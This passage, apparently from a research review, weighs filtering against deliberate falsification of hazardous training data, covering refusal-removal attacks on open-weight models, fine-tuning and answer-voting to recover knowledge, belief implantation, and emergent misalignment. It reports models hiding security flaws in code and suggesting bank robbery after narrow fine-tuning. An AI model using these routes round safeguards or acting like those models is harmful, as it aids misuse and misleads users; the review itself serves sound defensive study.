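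They could do this with two comparison models, one trained on the full corpus and one that never saw the hazardous domain. All three models would get the same attack with the same budget b, tuned separately to work as well as possible on each. If A(b) is a model's score afterwards, then

remaining advantage = (A_protected(b) − A_never(b)) / (A_full(b) − A_never(b)).

A value of 1 means the protection is gone, and a value of 0 means the protected model is no easier to restore than one that never learned the subject. Plotting the value for a range of budgets would avoid having to choose a single target level. Listing the price of the data alongside that of the computing would show what the attacker pays.

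The value can also fall below zero if the protected model learns more slowly than one that never had the knowledge. DETER's results suggest this is possible, at least for small models and small budgets. Falsified data would also have to slow learning this way to protect a model from fine-tuning better than deletion does.

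## Does corrupted data do better than leaving the data out?

O'Brien and colleagues tested this directly by adding false papers to the training data of their filtered models.

### False papers on dangerous subjects

The researchers started with the same 24,453 papers they used in their fine-tuning attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, rewrote the papers in two ways. For the subtle version, it changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and proteins, but left anything below college level unchanged so that the text would look plausible to a non-expert. For the radical version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information with school-level material about the parts of a cell. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data.

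Under the fine-tuning attack, the false papers seemed to slow the models' learning slightly, judging by multiple-choice questions. In other tests, they did no better than filtering alone, and they raised scores on hazardous biology more often than they lowered them.

False papers shouldn't teach a model correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models instead scored higher because training on so much biology text made them better at guessing from clues in the test. They also suspect that the models never formed coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each paper separately.

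Both explanations could be true. Better guessing would explain why some scores rose, and contradictions among the false papers would explain why those papers didn't lower scores. Contradictory falsehoods act like random errors, so they would leave a filtered model about as inaccurate as it already was.

Two more training runs could help separate the explanations. One would replace the false papers with the same amount of accurate text about harmless biology. If scores rose just as much, the biological vocabulary would probably be responsible. The other would use false papers that all follow a single description, as in synthetic document fine-tuning. If scores fell only in that run, that would mean the original papers lacked coherence. The test would also have to include the planted falsehoods as answer options, because otherwise the model couldn't choose them.

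A simpler explanation for the higher scores may be that the "false" papers taught the models some true biology that the filter had removed. The subtle rewrites kept elementary biology intact by design, and Claude may also have left some advanced facts uncorrupted. Separately scoring the questions whose answers survived the rewriting would show whether this happened.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach incompetence more generally, using the two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team. Claude rewrote answers to harmful requests so that they still looked helpful but would not work, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers. They then attacked the models in several ways, including five passes of fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with answers. GPT-4o graded the responses for refusal, correctness and detail.

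This training was largely ineffective, while circuit breaking worked on the same models. Both models were small, and the attacker's examples included the kind of answer the training was meant to prevent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can remove refusals but has no good answers to train on.

### False answers that appear after an attack

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) studies an attacker who removes an open-weight model's refusals by editing its weights. Public tools can do this in minutes, with no further training. Russinovich assumed that this attack would succeed and tried to make the resulting answers unreliable. His models keep their hazardous knowledge and still refuse dangerous requests, but they are meant to give false answers only after someone has removed the refusals.

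He first attacked each original model and collected its answers to dangerous requests. The attacked model then rewrote its answers as *decoys*, changing one critical element in each, such as a quantity or the order of two steps. Everything else was supposed to stay the same, including the confident tone. A decoy for sponge cake would give the right ingredients and baking time but the wrong oven temperature, such as 120 °C.

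Training simulates the attack while it adjusts the weights. The first stage lowers the combined loss

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 · L_benign.

L_decoy is low when the model gives the decoys while the simulated attack is on. The other two terms apply with the attack off. L_refuse is low when the model still refuses dangerous requests, and L_benign is low when its answers to harmless ones stay close to the original model's.

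After 300 steps of the first stage, the attacked model still gave many correct answers that it had not seen in training. Russinovich therefore added a second stage, in which he sampled 16 answers to each training request, had a judge grade them, and trained the model to prefer the flawed ones. He repeated this for up to eight rounds. On Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, the second stage had almost no effect without the first.

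A harmless experiment shows why the simulation matters. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin its answers to certain prompts with a fixed marker word. When he trained it under the simulated attack, the probability of the marker was 0.5% before a real attack and almost 100% afterwards. When he trained it normally, the probability was 78% before and 0.1% afterwards. A falsehood planted through normal training might likewise disappear when someone removes the refusals, although the experiment tested only a marker word.

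### How to grade a dangerous answer

A model that stops refusing isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. Because the usefulness of dangerous answers is hard to measure rigorously, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on such accidental damage.

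Russinovich had GPT-4.1 check three to seven critical elements of each answer and grade the weakest. An answer has a *fatal flaw* if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table shows the share of answers with a fatal flaw after an attack, for the seven models that met his criteria. It also shows how often someone could assemble a complete correct procedure by comparing 64 answers to the same request.

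| Model | Fatal flaws, original model | Fatal flaws, defended model | Complete procedure from 64 defended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 38% (uncertain) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

A dash means the comparison method didn't work well enough on the original model to give a valid result. For Qwen3.5-122B, human graders disagreed with the automated check of the method. An eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20% fatal flaws and failed the criteria.

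These percentages probably overstate the benefit. An expert who graded a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws but also found them in 40% of the answers that the judge had passed. If the judge makes these mistakes equally often on both kinds of model, a measured rate f corresponds to a true rate of

0.857f + 0.404(1 − f).

For Qwen3-14B, this changes the figure from 19% to 49% without the defence and from 90% to 81% with it, so the defence adds 32 percentage points rather than 71. When the expert directly compared paired answers from that model, only the defended answer had a flaw in 22 pairs, and only the original did in six. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

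An attacker who judges answers by their appearance would notice little difference. On one public set of harmful requests, a standard automatic grader gave attacked Qwen3-14B an average score of 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. But with the defence, 98% of the answers that scored at least 0.5 had fatal flaws, compared with 38% without it.

However, the decoys appear only after an attack on the weights. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3-14B with prompts, the model refused less than 2% of the requests, and only 19% of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same as for the original model. He accepted this limit because decoys in the unmodified model would change how it behaves for ordinary users. The defence also fails if the original weights are public, so it suits only models being released for the first time.

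### Comparing repeated answers

If a model gives the correct value in a tenth of its answers, an attacker may be able to find it by asking many times and taking the most common value. As with wrong labels, this works when the errors vary widely but can fail when many of them are the same.

Russinovich therefore designed each decoy to change one element to the same false value every time, but the trained models didn't always give that value. On Qwen3.5-27B, voting separately on each element recovered complete procedures for 63% of requests, even though half of the individual answers had fatal flaws. On Qwen3-14B, voting recovered complete procedures for only 8% of requests, compared with 75% on the original model.

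Votes on Qwen3-14B could also mislead an attacker. In a larger test with 74 requests, an attacker who accepted a procedure only when every vote was decisive would have accepted 15, and 10 of these contained a false critical element. On the original model, 98% of the accepted procedures were correct. On Qwen3.5-27B, the same rule accepted 13 of 24 procedures, all of them correct. Consistent falsehoods can therefore make agreement misleading, but Russinovich achieved this clearly on only one model.

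Choosing the best whole answer worked less well than voting on each part separately. For Qwen3-14B, no method of choosing among four answers succeeded on more than 18% of requests unless the attacker could already recognise correct ones. Having the attacked model check its own answers didn't help, because it flagged correct and false values alike.

Someone who can inspect activations and has graded examples can detect flawed answers fairly reliably. Detection helps an attacker avoid decoys, but it doesn't supply the correct values. Even when Russinovich combined this kind of detection with voting, he recovered complete procedures for fewer than 14% of requests.

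### What fine-tuning restores

Russinovich next fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on different kinds of data. The table shows the share of answers with fatal flaws and the share of critical elements that the answers stated correctly.

| Fine-tuning data | Fatal flaws | Correct elements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 16% |
| Correct harmless text, 300 steps | 60% | 16% |
| Correct harmless text, 3,000 steps | 42% | 16% |
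| 100 dangerous answers from another model | 30% | 38% |
| 80 falsified dangerous answers | 87% | 15% |
| *Original model, attacked but not fine-tuned* | *20%* | *53%* |

Training on harmless text halved the rate of fatal flaws without making the answers more accurate. The model replaced false values with vague statements or left them out, which gave the attacker fewer wrong instructions but no additional correct ones. The rate of fatal flaws was still falling at 3,000 steps, so more training might reduce it further.

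The dangerous answers came from a public model of a different family with its refusals removed, and nobody checked them before training. Training on a hundred of them more than doubled the defended model's share of correct elements. When Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked original model on the same answers, its share fell from 53% to 38%, matching the defended model's share after fine-tuning. By this measure, the planted falsehoods had no lasting effect of their own. However, an attacker who repaired the defended model this way still got a lower share of correct elements than one who attacked the original model and skipped this fine-tuning.

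The falsified answers left the defended model as unreliable as before and lowered the original model's share of correct elements from 53% to 16%. Russinovich concludes that a model learns whatever claims are in its fine-tuning data.

His result may also mean that the model learned a general habit of changing critical details. He had removed requests that closely resembled the test requests, so the 80 false answers could hardly have contained the particular errors that the original model then made on the test. The 100 mostly useful answers may have reduced this habit and let the model use knowledge it still had. The defended models' scores on WMDP, including its biology questions, had not fallen noticeably, which fits this explanation.

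If so, Fool's Gold has the weakness that Roger's proposed test is meant to detect, since correct answers to some questions help recover the answers to others. Filtering is less vulnerable, because a model that never learned the hazardous facts can't recover them just by no longer falsifying them.

An attack that rewarded Qwen3-14B only for complying with requests didn't repair the model, because the reward didn't depend on whether an answer was correct. After such training, 53% to 65% of its answers still had fatal flaws. Over half the answers would have failed even in the version that scored highest on the attacker's own measure.

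### When an attacker can check an answer

If dangerous information is left out of the training data, the model lacks it, but an attacker who notices this can look elsewhere without losing much time. A model trained on corrupted data may still contain the information, but the attacker has to work to find out which answers to trust.

The value of that wasted effort depends on what it costs to test an answer. Suppose each attempt costs c and a share f of answers is flawed. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost of reaching the first success is

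c / (1 − f).

The defence raises an attacker's expected effort from about 1.2c to 10c using the automated judge's figures for Qwen3-14B, or from about 2c to 5c with the expert's correction. If c is a few seconds of running a program, neither increase matters much, so falsification would probably work poorly for computer security. If c is several weeks of laboratory work, either increase might make an attacker give up.

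The attempts aren't fully independent. On the defended Qwen3-14B, all four answers were flawed for 54 of 74 test requests. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being flawed, this would have happened for about 48. Some correct answers are therefore harder to get by repetition than the formula suggests. But an attacker doesn't have to test a whole procedure if there is an easier way to check its parts.

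Russinovich estimated how much such checks would help by giving a simulated attacker a way to check whether a proposed value was correct, but not to look up the correct value. Using 64 answers per request from Qwen3-14B, the attacker obtained and accepted correct procedures for 4% of requests with no checks, 16% when it could check half the elements, and 42% when it could check them all. For 20 of the 100 elements, the correct value appeared in none of the 64 answers, so checking them could not have found it. A textbook or search engine could supply such a value, and Russinovich excludes attackers with such independent information from his main claim.

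Novices try to check what models tell them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult questions and access to several language models. 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Their checks were unreliable, since answers they were completely sure of scored only about 45% on average. Even so, they did better than people who had only the internet.

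Zhang, Knight and colleagues argue that plausible wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to try something else. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment compared people with and without language models. No group received deliberately falsified answers, so the results can't show how much effort such answers would waste.

Errors cause bigger setbacks in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, about half of them with access to language models. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Participants who used them first requested materials sooner than the others did, but requested the right materials about as often.

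Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, while experts can judge a model's suggestions critically. If so, deception would protect best against the people who depend most on the model. The trial can't show that errors alone stopped anyone, because only 5% of participants with language models and 7% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks. The novices could also repeat a task as often as they liked, and for one task they received test results within a day. A novice can learn from such feedback that something went wrong, but not necessarily which instruction caused it.

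The easiest way for an attacker to check a value may be to ask a second model. Two models with unrelated errors will rarely give the same false value, so a match is evidence that the value is correct. Russinovich didn't test voting across several models or using a second open-weight model as a checker. An attacker who already has an equally capable model without decoys has little reason to use the defended one. Falsification therefore matters most for a model that contains information other available models lack.

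How much effort false answers waste also depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence. An attacker who trusts a false answer may waste months on it, but one who has read that the model gives decoys may stop using the model immediately, as they would after a refusal. Russinovich argues that the defence still works once attackers know about it, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. The model would remain unreliable, but attackers might waste less effort on it.

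Models that lack knowledge also make things up, so they don't always differ sharply from models trained on corrupted data. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent false medical advice that nobody had planted. Developers can try to train this tendency away. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes training that pairs questions about the removed biology with refusal-style responses. Ordinary users benefit from this honesty, but attackers also learn that they need another source. To justify planting falsehoods in a filtered model, a developer would have to show that the falsehoods waste more of an attacker's effort than the model's own mistakes would.

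### Does disinformation survive correct data?

Rodriguez hoped that planted disinformation would reappear even after users fine-tuned the model on accurate information. The experiments with Fool's Gold count against this. After the defended model was fine-tuned on a hundred unchecked answers from another model, there was no measurable difference between it and the original in how many details they got right, even though the answers didn't cover the test questions. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on false papers slightly slowed learning on one kind of test but didn't make the models more resistant overall.

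His hope is better supported when the added data isn't about the dangerous subject. Training the defended model on correct, harmless text made its answers vaguer but no more accurate, and training that rewarded compliance left most of its answers flawed. An attacker with no source of correct answers may therefore be unable to remove the falsehoods. But filtering already withholds the information from that attacker, even if the attacker uses a jailbreak prompt, a case Fool's Gold doesn't cover.

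Neither experiment tested the most promising combination, removing the true pages before pretraining and then planting falsehoods that agree with each other. O'Brien and colleagues removed the true pages but used inconsistent false papers, while Russinovich used more consistent falsehoods on models that had already learned the truth. A fair test would take two filtered models, one trained on consistent falsehoods and one not, fine-tune both on the same correct text, and compare how much text each needs before its written answers become usable. It would also need to measure how long people spend on the wrong answers, since the falsehoods might waste an attacker's time even if both models recover equally fast.

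## Do larger models, reasoning and search restore what was taken away?

Fine-tuning on correct text can restore much of what developers try to remove, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune. A larger model might learn the correct information from the same corrupted data, a reasoning model might work it out, and a model with a search engine can look it up.

### Students that outdo their teachers

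Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong model can learn a task from a weak model's flawed answers. They fine-tuned a small "teacher" model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. A larger "student" model then trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. They measured

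gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

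Burns and colleagues often improved on this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues think the labels mostly drew out what the students had already learned about these tasks in pretraining. If so, an attacker could fine-tune a model that hides its knowledge on answers that are only partly right, and the model might fill in the rest from what it learned in pretraining. A model pretrained on filtered data would have less knowledge to draw on.

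However, a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers before. Burns and colleagues also used image models pretrained without labels. A teacher that classified 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly produced a student that classified 64% correctly, compared with 75% for a student trained on correct labels. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures how objects differ, which helped it avoid copying some of the teacher's mistakes. A model that knows ordinary biology well might similarly avoid learning some of the errors in text about a hazardous domain.

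### Which errors a larger model copies

Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though the training rewarded them for copying. This result depends on how easy the errors are to imitate, so it doesn't show that larger models will overcome every falsehood in corrupted training data.

To show this, Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's labels with others that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but quickly learned to copy errors that fell on the longest questions. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so that a student could copy it without understanding the task. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and rewarding confidence raised it only to about 5%.

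Longer training can also make the student learn more of the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, a student's performance depends mainly on the teacher's quality and the training objective, and too much training on weak labels makes the student overfit to them.

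### Larger models also absorb falsehoods

Planted beliefs are about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. Wang and colleagues planted their least plausible claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, in three Claude models of increasing ability (Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5), and overall belief stayed roughly constant. They found similar results in OpenAI's GPT models and in a set of models that differed only in size.

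Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On direct questions, nearly all the models gave the false answer, so size made little difference. When asked to choose between the true and false versions, the larger models chose the false one at least as often as the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the false beliefs were also strongest in the largest model.

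These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Slocum and colleagues developed it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and some other models scored up to 20% lower. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 23 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. In one set, most examples were book excerpts, and the harmful ones were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The evidence that larger models are also faster to learn hidden behaviour, which appears only after a trigger, was suggestive but inconclusive.

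The findings fit together once we look at what the training data has in common.

| Training data | Pattern in the errors | Effect of using a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a weaker model | Hard to imitate | Copies fewer errors |
| Documents that assert one false claim | The same throughout | Believes the claim as strongly or more so |
| Ordinary text with a few harmful examples | The same in every harmful example | Learns the harmful behaviour faster |

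A larger model needs fewer examples to learn a pattern and brings more knowledge to the task. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the labels were right often enough that the true task was the easiest pattern to learn, and the student models already knew much of it. In the experiments with planted claims, every document on the subject supported the falsehood, so the falsehood was the pattern to learn. Bowen and colleagues' harmful examples were a tiny share of the data, but the book excerpts didn't contradict them.

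Larger models should therefore be less affected by scattered or contradictory errors, such as those in the papers that O'Brien and colleagues rewrote separately, but not necessarily by a consistent falsehood. A falsehood that a larger model has learned more strongly isn't necessarily harder to correct, because a model that learns it from fewer documents may also need fewer documents to learn the correction.

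### Piecing together a missing fact

Even if every page that states a fact is deleted, a model may be able to infer the fact from the remaining data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this with harmless facts. The researchers replaced the names of Paris, Tokyo and three other cities with random numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between these cities and places the model knew. For example, "City 50337" was 16,900 km from Sydney.

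No single statement identifies the city. Its distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney, and its distance from a second place narrows this to at most two points. A third distance usually shows which point is correct. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only places at least 2,000 km from the city so that a nearby place wouldn't reveal the answer.

Without writing out any reasoning, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and it could answer questions about the city's country and food. It consistently beat a baseline that measured how often it would be right by chance. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and worked out mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs.

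GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and didn't let it reason about them. This suggests that the model had combined the evidence during training rather than when it answered. A developer would find nothing to remove by checking documents one at a time, and would see no inference by monitoring the model's written reasoning.

But the experiment gave the model far more help than a filtered corpus would. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each city, all with the same label and in a similar form. Its earlier training had already covered where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a new label to facts it had already learned. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex facts. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used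 to compare them, so the ability may grow with scale.

Later work has found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. A model trained to give flawed answers about dangerous subjects might likewise be able to tell an attacker who asks that it does this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to make inferences about new data.

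The best evidence about hazardous knowledge comes from filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did little better than guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options, so they hadn't inferred many of the missing facts from the remaining text. In other teams' experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models, so inference wasn't yet making up for the missing data. However, these models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs without a reasoning stage.

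### Can reasoning expose a planted error?

A planted falsehood is easiest to expose when it contradicts something the developer left alone. Suppose gravity weakens with the nth power of distance. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r, the time T that it takes to go round the sun satisfies

T² ∝ rⁿ⁺¹.

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. Under the true inverse-square law, Jupiter's year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years, which is correct. Under the planted inverse-cube law, it should last √(5.2⁴), or about 27 Earth years. A model that has learned the length of Jupiter's year therefore has enough information to reject the planted law.

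To prevent this, a developer has to falsify the consequences as well or invent a reason why they don't follow. Slocum and colleagues gave each false claim a detailed background story partly for this purpose, since a change to gravity, for example, could also affect the length of a year.

In their experiments, reasoning rarely exposed planted claims, even when there were contradictions to find. They planted six claims of varying plausibility in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and prompted it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. They also tried four ways of making it reason for longer, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens, but none consistently weakened the planted beliefs. More reasoning also did little to help when the prompt included full descriptions of both versions.

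The model switched between the true claim and the planted false one during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. These switches were usually towards the truth for obvious errors and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. In one answer about baking cakes, the model cited 350 °F as common advice, compared it with the planted 450 °F, and chose 450 °F.

Teaching models about the technique didn't help them reject the false claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of synthetic document fine-tuning before planting the claims. Those models believed the claims as strongly as models without this training.

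A model may act on a falsehood even when it can recognise it as false. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. They then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it identified the claim as false when shown the true and false versions.

These results are encouraging for developers, but the researchers didn't test reasoning beyond about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because Qwen3-32B began repeating itself at that point. Current reasoning models can work on a hard problem for much longer. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training hasn't yet rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs, and that future training might. An attacker could also ask the model for specific checks, such as working out the length of Jupiter's year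 from the planted law, instead of telling it to think critically.

Some facts can't be checked this way. The result of the 2022 vote in Kansas and the exact value measured in a particular experiment don't follow from the other facts a model has learned, so an attacker needs an outside source for them.

### Giving the model the missing page

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a filtered model gets the missing information in its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 papers close to bioweapons research. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The prompt contained only the question in the "closed-book" version and also included the abstract in the "open-book" version.

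Filtering had kept these facts out of the models' weights but hadn't affected their ability to read, so the filtered models did well on the open-book test. A search tool could supply the same kind of text as the test did. Simulated searches likewise weakened the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues had planted.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at the open-book test, even though the prompt contained the answer. This makes sense because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whether the information comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to attacks that used prompts with 16 example questions and answers, and to attacks that used optimised changes to the model's activations.

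O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models before giving them the open-book test, and none of their defences withstood this combined attack. This is probably because fine-tuning stopped the scrambling and the abstract supplied the facts that filtering had removed. The attacker only had to make the model able to read about the field again, not teach it the whole field. That might not require hazardous text, because fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had quickly undone circuit breaking in models without filtering.

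O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right page could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This objection is fair where one page answers the question, as in their test, but weaker where someone has to find, understand and combine many papers. In a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices did better with language models than with the internet alone, although those models also had their own knowledge of biology.

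Training can improve a model's use of supplied text without adding to the facts it remembers. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training a model on rewritten public documents, with questions that it couldn't answer from memory. The model's score rose from 62.6 to 69.8 on a test of understanding long texts and from 47.4 to 63.8 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but fell from 20.9 to 18.7 on recalling facts. Training a model this way for ordinary users would probably also make it better at using hazardous text that someone pastes in, and perhaps more likely to disregard a falsehood planted in its training data.

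### Specific facts and general skills

Withholding or falsifying data works best for abilities that depend on specific facts which appear in few documents and don't follow from common knowledge. Parts of virology are like this. Some WMDP-Bio questions are about a particular study's findings, and a model that has never seen the study has little basis for an answer. Others are about likely difficulties with a general kind of procedure, and a model could answer some of these with ordinary biology and common sense.

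Much of hacking requires programming skill. To find a weakness in a program, a model has to follow what the program does with its input, just as it would to fix an ordinary bug. A developer can withhold the details of known flaws in particular products, but these details are often public, and a model with a search engine can read them. The developer could withhold the underlying skill only by making the model worse at programming.

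Corrupting the training data for that skill is no easier. If a model learned false rules about how a programming language handles memory, its ordinary code would fail too. A model that can run programs could also find and correct many of these errors.

Most dangerous projects would need both facts and skills. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen would need specific facts, but also help with reading papers, planning work and finding out why an experiment failed. A model can learn much of the skill for this from harmless subjects, so a model trained on data with virology filtered out lacks some of the facts but can still help a person who supplies them.

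How much a filtered model with a search engine can help depends on how well it learns an unfamiliar subject from documents, which is harder than finding an answer in an abstract. On the main test of this ability in *Learning to Learn from Context*, the newly trained model scored 24.6%, and another recent model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scored 23.9%. A filtered model may thus answer single questions well but give poor guidance on a long project in a field it never studied. This limitation will probably shrink, because ordinary users also want models that can learn from the documents they provide.

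## What does deliberate falsification cost?

Most people who ask a model about viruses have legitimate reasons. A model trained on falsified virology would mislead students, clinicians and vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Training on falsehoods can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to virology, and it may make the developer harder to trust.

### Errors on neighbouring subjects

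A developer wants a planted falsehood to change a model's related beliefs a little, because that consistency makes the falsehood harder to expose. After Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, for example, its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance changed too. In virology, such changes would also introduce errors into answers to questions that people ask for legitimate reasons.

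The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured this spread in two Llama 3 models. Its author fine-tuned them on synthetic documents supporting one of three false claims. For each claim, the author collected 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. A truth probe then estimated the probability the model assigned to each statement before and after fine-tuning.

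| Planted claim | Change in the claim, 3B model | Change in related statements, 3B | Change in the claim, 8B model | Change in related statements, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking tips | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The falsehoods spread less in the larger model, which also changed less on unrelated statements. But 20 statements per claim is a small sample. And the bakery example comes from a much larger model, so size alone probably doesn't prevent errors from spreading.

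The post also reports that training on false documents left models less able to distinguish plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probabilities of the two kinds of statement fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may explain much of the drop.

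Standard exams may miss such errors, as they did with Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models. The unchanged chemistry score in Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore only weakly reassuring.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can affect a model's answers on unexpected subjects. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Perhaps more often, the effects are weaker on subjects less related to the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports this pattern for models trained on political conversations, although the training still affected a separate test of gender bias. If falsified virology follows the same pattern, errors would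 be most common in the subjects closest to it, which are the ones that clinicians and vaccine researchers ask about.

### A model that doesn't know and a model that is wrong

Vaccine researchers need some of the same facts about how viruses grow and spread as an attacker would. If a model admits that it lacks such a fact, the researcher has to look it up elsewhere, at a cost s. Suppose instead that the model answers confidently and a share f of its answers is wrong. The researcher checks an answer with probability v, also at cost s, and loses H by acting on a wrong one. If every check catches the error, the average cost is

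v·s + (1 − v)·f·H.

A researcher who doesn't check every answer loses more time on average than one who looks up every fact if the share of wrong answers, multiplied by the hours each one wastes, exceeds the hours a lookup takes. Suppose a lookup takes one hour, a wrong answer wastes 160 hours of laboratory work, and 90% of the answers are wrong. Even a researcher who checks 83% of answers, the share of novices who tried to verify answers in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study, would lose about 25 hours per question on average instead of one. For a clinician, a wrong answer could also harm a patient.

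Falsification is meant to impose this loss on attackers, but legitimate users of the same model suffer it too. A company that hosts its model can give trusted users a version without the falsehoods, whereas everyone who downloads open weights gets the same model. Russinovich's Fool's Gold largely avoids the problem because its false answers appear only after someone has edited the weights.

Suppression and filtering have drawbacks for legitimate users too, but a developer can train a filtered model to admit what it doesn't know. Doing the same with a model trained on falsified data would defeat the purpose of the falsification.

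### When wrong answers change a model's conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

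*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers never did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

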